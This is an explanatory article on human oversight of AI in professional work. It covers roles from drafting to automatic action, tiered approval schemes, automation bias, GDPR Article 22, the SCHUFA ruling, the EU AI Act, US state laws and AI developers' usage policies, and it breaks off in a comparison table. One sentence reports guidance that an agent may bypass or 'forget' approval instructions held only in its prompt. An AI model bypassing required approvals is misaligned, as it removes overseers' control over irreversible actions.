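# Human oversight of AI in healthcare, finance, law and HR: what AI may draft, what a person must approve and what runs automatically

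## Three roles for AI in professional work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people approve, supervise or check what an AI system does, and can stop or correct it. It is now a practical matter in medicine, finance, law and human resources (HR), where AI systems write clinical notes, propose ledger entries, prepare court documents and rank job applicants. Many of these systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers call such a system an agent when it can also act in other software, for instance by sending an email, changing a customer's record or making a payment.

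Organisations often describe their safeguard as a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different arrangements. A person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a single transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate an incident afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on the progress and limits of AI agents, points out that each position gives the person different information, so someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. A more useful question is therefore who performs the *execution*, the step that gives the AI's work its effect, such as sending, signing, posting, filing, paying or deciding.

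### One letter, handled three ways

Take a letter telling a job applicant that the company will not interview her. In a *draft-only role*, the AI writes the letter, and a recruiter reads it, makes any necessary changes and sends it. In a *human-approved role*, the AI prepares the complete action, including the address and the new entry in the applicant database, and holds it until the recruiter clicks "approve". The software then sends the letter and closes the file.

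In a *bounded automatic role*, the AI sends a rejection letter without a person's approval, within limits the company has set. The company might allow this only when an applicant for a driving job has stated that they have no driving licence. If the applicant's answer is unclear, the AI passes the case to a recruiter, which is called *escalation*. Someone later checks a sample of the letters.

The draft-only and human-approved roles look alike, since a person acts last in one and nearly last in the other. What separates them is mostly effort. A recruiter who must open and send each letter has at least handled it, while a recruiter with an approval queue can clear forty letters in a minute. (She can of course send forty drafts unread as well.)

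One approval can also cover many actions. CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks its user before it edits files, but the permission lasts for the whole session, and permission to run a shell command can apply permanently within a project. Similarly, a recruiter who approves the rule "reject everyone who scores below 60" has not approved any particular rejection letter. The AI that sends the letters is acting in a bounded automatic role, whatever the company calls it.

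When an action needs a person's approval, the software must be unable to execute it until that person has approved it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that companies should enforce approval through the system's own controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt.

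A *reserved action* is one that a law, a professional rule or a company's own policy keeps for a person. If a company reserves all rejections for its recruiters, for example, the AI can draft the rejection letter but never send it. The law has separate tests for whether a recruiter's click counts as a human decision.

### When a draft already contains the decision

The three roles describe the last step, and much may happen before it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can be highly automated in analysis and entirely manual in action.

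Earlier work used a single scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels range from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts while ignoring the human. At the levels between, the computer narrows the options to a few, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the person approves, allows a limited time for a veto, or acts first and then informs the person. These levels still describe many products, but a single scale cannot show that a system may take over most of the judgement and still leave the final act to a person.

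An AI with a draft-only role can still determine an outcome if the reviewer sees only part of the material. Suppose that 300 people apply for a post, the AI reads and ranks every application, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and picks five to interview. The AI's ranking eliminated the other 280 applicants, because nobody read their applications. In the terms of the 2000 model, gathering and analysis were almost fully automatic, and selection looks manual only because a person chose from the list. The same thing can happen with a case summary that leaves out a document, if the lawyer reads only the summary.

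X0PA, a recruitment-software company whose practice IMDA describes, has people check both the shortlist and the final selection. Its recruiters see matching scores and the reasons for a ranking, and can override it. The company also trains them on the system's known weaknesses, including misreading unusual career paths and evaluating candidates with little recorded history less confidently. These measures are sensible, but a faulty ranking would push applicants with unusual careers towards the bottom of the list, so checking the shortlist protects them only if recruiters also look at candidates who were left off it.

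Later researchers have doubted how well such models predict human performance. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four functions are still useful for finding where a choice was made, but they don't predict whether the person at the end of the process will notice a bad one.

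### How organisations sort actions

Reversibility is the feature that comes up most often in written guidance. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that sends emails to outsiders. It also warns that a change becomes hard to undo once it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. Its list of irreversible actions that may call for approval includes sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data. The rejection letter belongs on that list because, although a company can write again and apologise, by then the applicant may have taken another job or the post may be filled.

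The size of the possible harm is separate from whether it can be undone, since even a trivial mistake can be permanent. The amount of money involved is only a rough measure of harm, but software can enforce a limit on it exactly. For example, an agent can pay invoices up to a set amount and ask a person to approve larger ones. A limit per payment doesn't prevent a long run of wrong payments just below it.

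Many organisations also consider whether a decision goes for or against the person it affects. An *adverse decision* refuses, reduces or ends something that a person has or has asked for. A company might let an AI invite applicants to interview automatically but forbid it to reject them, although both actions rest on the same score. This makes sense because an interviewer will probably notice when the AI has invited the wrong person, whereas the company may never learn of a wrongful rejection, which harms the applicant.

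Whether a task requires a licence or signature does not depend on the risk of the individual case. A routine repeat prescription may still need a licensed prescriber. The requirement also determines who may review the output. A *qualified reviewer* has the competence, and the licence where the law requires one, to judge the output and change it. IMDA gives the example of people who create software by describing it to an AI and may lack the engineering knowledge to assess the code.

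In a case study published by IMDA, Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, scored every type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, on reversibility, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with the employee who asked and without an engineer. For another 30%, including corrections to the mapping between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which a qualified engineer must approve before it goes ahead. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use.

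Whether a person can realistically review an action depends on the employer's capacity, not on how much harm the action could do, so this test could easily become an excuse for skipping review. If an action is dangerous and nobody has time to check it, the AI should not be allowed to take it. Dayos reached that conclusion for its riskiest requests, though it intends to reconsider some of them as safeguards improve.

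### Two written schemes

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises customers who build agents to sort actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and go ahead while an operator is aware of them. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for explicit human approval. "Notify" actions belong to the bounded automatic role because nobody has to agree to them, and the notice helps only if the operator can still undo what the agent did.

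AWS explains how approval works in more detail than most sources. The customer writes the tiers into rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. An automated filter removes outputs that break policy, so reviewers spend their time on ambiguous cases. Each request shows the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the task history. If the reviewer does not respond in time, the request moves to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. A log records who made each decision and why.

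Workday, which sells HR and finance software, also uses three categories but defines the last one differently. "Largely automated" work is high-volume, low-impact and reversible, and follows clear rules. In "human-in-the-loop" work, the AI proposes and people review and approve. "Human-in-command" covers decisions with material legal, financial, ethical or personal consequences, where a person makes the final decision and the AI's output is only one input. In Workday's examples, an AI may draft communications but not distribute them, and may screen candidates but not reject them on its own.

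Under the AWS tiers, an agent could send the rejection letter once a recruiter had approved it, whereas Workday's examples suggest that the AI would only draft it and a recruiter would make the decision and send the letter. AWS has no tier for actions that an agent may never perform, so a customer that wants to reserve actions for people has to add one. Workday's limit on screening only keeps the AI from rejecting anyone single-handedly, so a recruiter could meet it by confirming a ranked list without reading the applications.

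Such schemes can also change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. That is reasonable in principle, but a long record of approvals is evidence of reliability only if the people approving actually checked the agent's work.

### Automation bias and later review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can affect competent, well-meaning reviewers, particularly when the output is usually right and the queue is long. Researchers have measured how many errors get past reviewers in clinical work. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since few changes and fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. Neither figure is conclusive, because reviewers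 of a very accurate agent would also change little. A firmer test would be to add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

*Retrospective review* means checking all or a sample of actions after they have taken effect. It suits large numbers of reversible actions, where prior approval would be a greater burden than the occasional mistake. At Dayos, a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of the automatic IT actions every two weeks and can still correct a wrong password reset then. The same audit of rejection letters might reveal a faulty rule and spare later applicants, but it would often come too late for those already rejected.

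### What firms report about their approval rules

The best independent evidence comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey drew 196 responses, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that they do not describe the whole sector. About 80% of these firms had deployed agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most of these agents recommend actions while people decide and act, and only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

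*45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports a survey on how companies decide where to require human approval. The research firm Centiment conducted it in July 2026 for Zapier, which sells workflow automation with a built-in approval step. The 518 respondents were all American directors, vice-presidents and top executives at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy.

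Companies most often based their approval rules on regulation (66%), followed by reversibility (52%) and money value or business impact (49%). Rules varied by department at 62% of companies. Among executives, 26% said that people at their companies approve every AI action they can feasibly review, 29% said they approve most, 30% said they intervene only when the stakes are high, and 15% said there is no human approval. Gillespie also claims that companies that approve everything they feasibly can get no better output than those that intervene only in high-stakes work, but the published results include no comparison of output quality that would support this.

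Other surveys disagree even about whether human oversight is increasing or decreasing. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), written for the software vendor JumpCloud, reported that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. Over the same period, the share allowing such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. The consultancy KPMG, however, found a "sharp increase" in requirements for people to validate what agents produce. The surveys used different samples and may have measured different things. Both could be accurate if companies are dropping approval in advance and adding validation afterwards.

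Definitions matter at least as much for autonomy. Banking Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 93% of the financial firms that had deployed agents gave them autonomy. This need not contradict the British regulators' figure of 2%, which is for *broad* autonomy, because even an agent that sorts incoming mail without asking anyone has some autonomy.

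## When the law counts a decision as made by a person

The law may treat a rejection as automated even if a recruiter clicked "approve" on it. Legislators in Europe and the United States have specified what a person must know, read and be able to change before her involvement counts. If she doesn't meet those requirements, the decision can be banned in one jurisdiction, while another may only require that people be notified.

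### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 words this restriction as an individual right, but the EU's highest court, the CJEU, read it as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A company can therefore break it even if nobody has invoked the right.

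A decision can still count as based "solely" on automated processing when a person merely clicks to approve it, according to the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) from Europe's data protection authorities. The guidelines warn companies not to fabricate human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention", which, taken literally, would let a company avoid the rules with one click per case. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also looked for a real human contribution in its 2023 rulings on Uber and Ola drivers.

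Legal effects include the end of a contract or the loss of a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of automated decisions that people should not have to accept: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 therefore covers an automatic job rejection, even though the applicant had no legal right to the job.

A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the European guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, but an employer with tens of thousands of applicants might need software to sift out irrelevant applications. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

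A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automation must provide the same rights. A human reviews the decision only after it is made, and only if the person asks. An employer that qualifies for an exception can therefore let AI make decisions automatically within set limits and reopen only the cases of applicants who object.

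### SCHUFA, where the score was the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

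The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Because SCHUFA's calculation was itself the decision, the judges did not need to examine what the bank's staff did afterwards.

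They also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would owe her one but couldn't give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the company that has the information. It also makes the scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law supplied one, since the statute covered using scores but not producing them.

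The ruling's reach is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the Court relied on the national court's description of how lenders behave. "Almost all cases" is a finding about German banks, and the judgment sets no threshold. The answer might be different if lenders refused only half of low-scoring applicants. The worry about a gap also depended on a separate company doing the scoring. An employer that scores applicants with its own software has the information those applicants need, so the question is whether its recruiter does more than confirm the result.

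The ruling still poses a risk for companies that sell AI. A vendor that supplies only candidate scores could be the one making automated decisions if employers nearly always follow those scores, even though its role looks draft-only and every decision is left to the employer.

### Preparing and deciding under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. These uses include selecting job applicants, managing workers, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits and assisting judges. They are legal, but the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

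Genuine human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't remove an applicant-ranking system from the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether that purpose is on the list. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to listed systems.

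Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the Act sets no minimum time per case and does not require a person to approve every output.

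Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The idea is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly and gives examples to show which systems would qualify.

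A visa-processing system may turn scanned papers into text, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides some of them or suggests whether the applicant is credible. Software for benefits officers may look up the relevant legal provisions, because that information is general. If it recommends an outcome for a particular claimant, it does more than prepare the assessment.

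An AI that improves finished work may make a decision clearer or flag contradictions in it. It may not propose a substantially different answer, and its changes should not affect anyone's rights or economic position. A system that looks for unusual patterns, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, may do slightly more, because its findings can lead a person to revise the earlier assessment. That person must then reconsider what the original assessor took into account and the discrepancy the system found.

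A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Scoring a borrower or ranking job applicants is profiling almost by definition. The rule also applies to systems that profile staff. One example in the draft guidelines is software that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

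Article 6(3) is the closest EU law comes to a line between drafting and deciding. An AI that only polishes the wording of a recruiter's rejection letter would probably count as drafting, but one that tells her whom to reject counts as deciding, even if she writes and sends every letter herself. A provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between several modules or agents, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influences the decision.

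The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies, so it can easily be too lenient, and the mistake may stand until an authority investigates. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The Commission published the guidelines as a consultation draft in May 2026, so the examples may change.

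The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. A briefing by the law firm William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (a delay of sixteen months) and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (twelve months). In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions.

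### Britain, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the British version, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The Act does not otherwise list what a reviewer must know or read, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

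The British Act also generally allows a company to automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act still tightly restricts decisions that use sensitive data. A company whose reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions may therefore need only to provide these safeguards in Britain, whereas in the EU it needs one of the exceptions.

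California's privacy regulations are more specific about the reviewer. They apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information.
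- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of these conditions, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. None of these duties apply if the reviewer meets all three conditions, so businesses have a strong incentive to say that the reviewer does.

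In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI, but it never took effect. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law on constitutional grounds with the support of the US Department of Justice, and that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

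Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about a person in areas including employment, lending, insurance and healthcare. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate, draft or present information for human review. This exclusion resembles the European exemption for preparatory work, but Colorado's law explicitly lists drafting.

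Colorado does not require a person to make the decision. A company must say that it uses the software and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the software's role. The person affected can then ask for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also examine the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not "default to the system output". California's three conditions do not state that last requirement as directly.

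Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company will need specific evidence to refuse human review as commercially unreasonable. Relevant factors include the cost of review, the potential harm to the person and the availability of qualified staff.

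The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (late November 2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### An officer with 200 applications an hour

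Suppose a recruitment officer handles 200 job applications an hour, or one every 18 seconds. For each one, she sees a name, a score and a recommendation to reject or invite, and she clicks to confirm. She is allowed to disagree with the software but almost never does.

Under the GDPR, her employer would struggle to show that she made these decisions. She has the authority to disagree with the score, which helps, but there is little sign that she considers anything else. Her speed alone doesn't prove that she isn't deciding, because some cases are simple. It takes only a few seconds to reject an applicant for a driving job who has no driving licence. If an outside vendor supplies the scores and the employer nearly always follows them, the vendor's scoring could also count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. Unless an exception applies, the practice is unlawful. Even with an exception, a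 rejected applicant who asks for human intervention must get more than another 18-second review.

Her work would probably be classified the same way under British law, because the decisions come almost entirely from profiling. The employer could still continue if it provided the safeguards and the scoring used no sensitive data. Under California's rules, she may well meet the requirement to know how to read the score, and she has the required authority to change the result, but she does not meet the requirement to review the other relevant information. The employer therefore owes applicants a notice and either a way to opt out or a qualifying appeal.

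The AI Act and Colorado's law apply however fast the officer works. The scoring system is high-risk under Annex III because it evaluates job applicants, and it can't be exempt because it profiles them. From December 2027, a rate of 200 an hour would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight, though no rule forbids it outright. Colorado's duties to notify and explain apply because the score influences the outcome. If an applicant requests a review, someone else would have to do it, or the same officer with much more time.

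If the employer cut her load to ten applications an hour, and she read each file and sometimes overruled the score, she would pass California's test. In most cases, the decision would also no longer be solely automated under European or British law. The AI Act would still cover the system. Colorado's law probably would too, because under an interim draft of its rules, a score was presumed to have influenced any decision that matched it (National Law Review, *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). An employer could rebut this presumption, but it applied to an internal promotion tool even if the manager interviewed every candidate and read their files.

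Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at a public hearing in October disagreed about that proposal. Some wanted the test to depend on how far the company relied on the software, while others supported the presumption. The critics have a point, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate score. But a company can easily claim later that its reviewer reached the same conclusion independently, and a rejected applicant has almost no way to disprove it.

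### Ben Green's objection

Tests like California's assume that an informed person with enough time and authority can correct the machine's errors. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame the reviewer for errors.

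Green draws much of his evidence from research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, but he notes that people also override machines badly. Studies of American courts found that judges often departed from risk-assessment tools' recommendations, sometimes in ways that widened racial disparities. In experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen, members of the public used an algorithm to help them predict whether defendants would break their bail conditions or borrowers would default. The participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Explanations of an algorithm's output don't reliably solve the problem, because they can make people trust wrong answers more.

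One of his examples of a legitimised tool is the commercial risk score in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider when sentencing. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the score. If judges are poor at recognising a wrong score, that freedom is a weak reason to allow its use.

Green proposes making institutions responsible before a tool goes into use. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval. The proposal does not transfer easily to private employers, which have no obvious public body to approve their hiring software.

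There is also evidence that people can do better than Green suggests. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff were trained and had information beyond the score, whereas Green and Chen tested members of the public on short case descriptions. The officer with 18 seconds per applicant may be as well trained as the hotline staff, but she doesn't have time to use that training.

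*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, accepts that adding a person often fails to correct a system's errors, but points out that people serve other purposes too, such as treating someone with dignity or taking responsibility for the outcome. A rejected applicant may want someone to hear about a year spent caring for a parent, even if this makes decisions no more accurate on average. That is a good reason to keep the right to human intervention, but it doesn't justify using a faulty score.

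Green's objection is strongest where having a reviewer releases a company from its other duties, as in California. It is weaker against the AI Act, which requires accuracy and risk management as well as oversight. His demand for evidence that oversight works is reasonable in either case. None of these laws requires a reviewer to catch a minimum number of wrong scores, so an employer could pass California's test with a recruiter who is well informed and has full authority but misses most of them.

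## What AI developers require of their customers

An employer that ranks applicants with a commercial AI model must follow the developer's terms as well as the law, and the terms can require human review where the law would allow full automation. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs the Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which govern ChatGPT and the company's other models, took effect on 20 November.

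### Anthropic's qualified reviewer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas in which Claude's advice or decisions about an individual count as "high-risk AI recommendations". A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before an individual receives it as advice or anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result.

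The customer must also clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI helped produce it, but need not name Claude. The duty applies even after a careful review, so a recruiter who reads every file must still make sure applicants know AI was used.

Six of the areas cover most of the work in medicine, finance, law and HR:

- Legal: advising an individual on their rights, obligations or liability, or on what to do in a specific matter, and preparing documents for them to sign or file.
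- Medical: diagnosing a condition, interpreting someone's symptoms or test results, and recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment, including the dose.
- Finance: making a personalised recommendation to buy, sell, hold or allocate among specific investments, advising an individual on their own taxes, and preparing a tax return for them to sign or file.
- Credit: approving or denying a loan, setting its amount, rate or limit, reducing or closing an existing one, and producing a credit score used for these decisions.
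- Insurance: underwriting or pricing a policy, deciding a claim, deciding on coverage, prior authorisation or medical necessity, and cancelling or declining to renew a policy.
- Employment: screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates, hiring, promoting or demoting, setting shifts, hours or pay, and evaluating, disciplining or dismissing workers.

The other five are housing, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Criminal justice is not on the list because Anthropic bans customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions there, even with human review. The ban covers decisions such as whom to arrest and how long a sentence should be.

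The list explicitly includes ranking and scoring, so an employer cannot avoid the rule by saying that the AI only sorted the applications. It does not include ordinary bookkeeping or payments to suppliers.

### Work that needs no reviewer

The requirements don't apply when Claude explains what a law says or how a treatment works without applying it to someone's circumstances, or when it helps a patient understand a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. Internal drafting, research, summarising and analysis are also exempt as long as they are not "the ultimate" recommendation delivered. Most draft-only work therefore has no formal requirements, even though a summary that omits an important document can change the outcome of a case.

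Claude may also carry out a decision that a person has already made, or apply a fixed rule or formula, if it exercises no judgement about the individual. An employer could therefore let it reject applicants for a driving job who say they have no driving licence. The exemption should not apply to a rule that rejects everyone who scores below 60 if Claude produced the scores, because it has then already exercised judgement about each applicant. The policy gives no example of this kind, however.

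Some favourable decisions do not need human review. Where the law permits, Claude may pay an insurance claim, approve coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. The decision must be "wholly favorable" to the individual, so partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions do not qualify. If someone claims £1,000, for example, the AI can pay the full sum without review, but a qualified person must review a payment of £900. It is less clear whether review is required when the £100 difference is the excess in the customer's policy. This exception waives only the review, so the claimant should presumably still be told that AI was involved. Some health insurance statutes also treat denials differently from approvals.

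This exception does not extend to credit, housing or employment. A bank needs a reviewer even to approve a loan in full, and an employer needs one to invite an applicant to interview, because "advancing" a candidate is a listed act. Anthropic does not explain this choice, but two plausible reasons are that a borrower may be unable to repay a loan and that interviewing one applicant may mean not interviewing another.

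### OpenAI's move from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The new version prohibits the automation of high-stakes *actions*, which include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects someone's safety, legal rights, use of essential services or similarly important interests. The areas still include employment, credit, insurance, law and medicine, but the list is no longer complete because it now begins with "such as".

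The change matters most for agents. Suppose a client tells a financial adviser to move her pension into safer funds, and the adviser's AI agent chooses when and how to sell. Under the old wording, the adviser could say that the client had made the decision and the agent only carried it out. Under the new wording, the sale is clearly a transaction that needs human review. OpenAI does not define human review, so it is unclear whether the client's original instruction counts. Anthropic expressly exempts carrying out a decision that a person has made, but an agent that chose which funds to buy would be making a new recommendation.

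Under a separate clause, OpenAI's customers who build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence must ensure "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also may not imply that the AI itself holds a licence. Apart from this clause, OpenAI sets no qualification for reviewers. It doesn't say whether they must act before the step takes effect, and it doesn't generally require customers to tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them. It also doesn't exempt fixed rules or favourable decisions, so an insurer that automatically pays claims in full might break OpenAI's terms if the payment materially affects the claimant, but would comply with Anthropic's.

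### Earlier versions

Anthropic introduced its rules on human review before its agents. According to its *Updating our Usage Policy*, it introduced them because some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) required review by "a qualified professional in that field" in seven broad categories, including automatically published journalism. The rule covered content for consumers or the public and decisions about an individual.

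A year later, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed these requirements. From 15 September 2025 they would apply only when a model's outputs were consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses. The post listed employment among the high-risk uses. But if only an employer's own recruiters saw Claude's ranking of applicants, the employer could argue that no output was consumer-facing, even though the ranking determined who got an interview.

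That argument fails under the current text, because ranking candidates is a listed act no matter who sees the result. The word "individual" keeps part of the 2025 limit, so the legal area covers a lawyer who uses Claude to advise a tenant but not one who uses it to advise a company on a contract. According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, the previous policy required disclosure when outputs went directly to individuals. The current policy also requires disclosure to the person a decision is about, even if she never sees the output.

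Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. But *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, says that a customer or a company's own legal department can now cite the explicit wording against a team. For an employer that relied on the consumer-facing limit, the change is substantive.

### Eight tasks under both policies

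The table applies the two texts to two tasks from each sector. It leaves aside local law, which may be stricter.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a chart for the treating doctor | No review required | No review required, since nothing happens automatically |
| Propose a dose for a patient | Qualified review before the patient relies on it or staff act on it | Human review before any automatic step; a licensed professional if the tool advises patients |
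| Prepare an individual's tax return | Qualified review before the taxpayer gets it to sign or file | Human review if the AI submits it |
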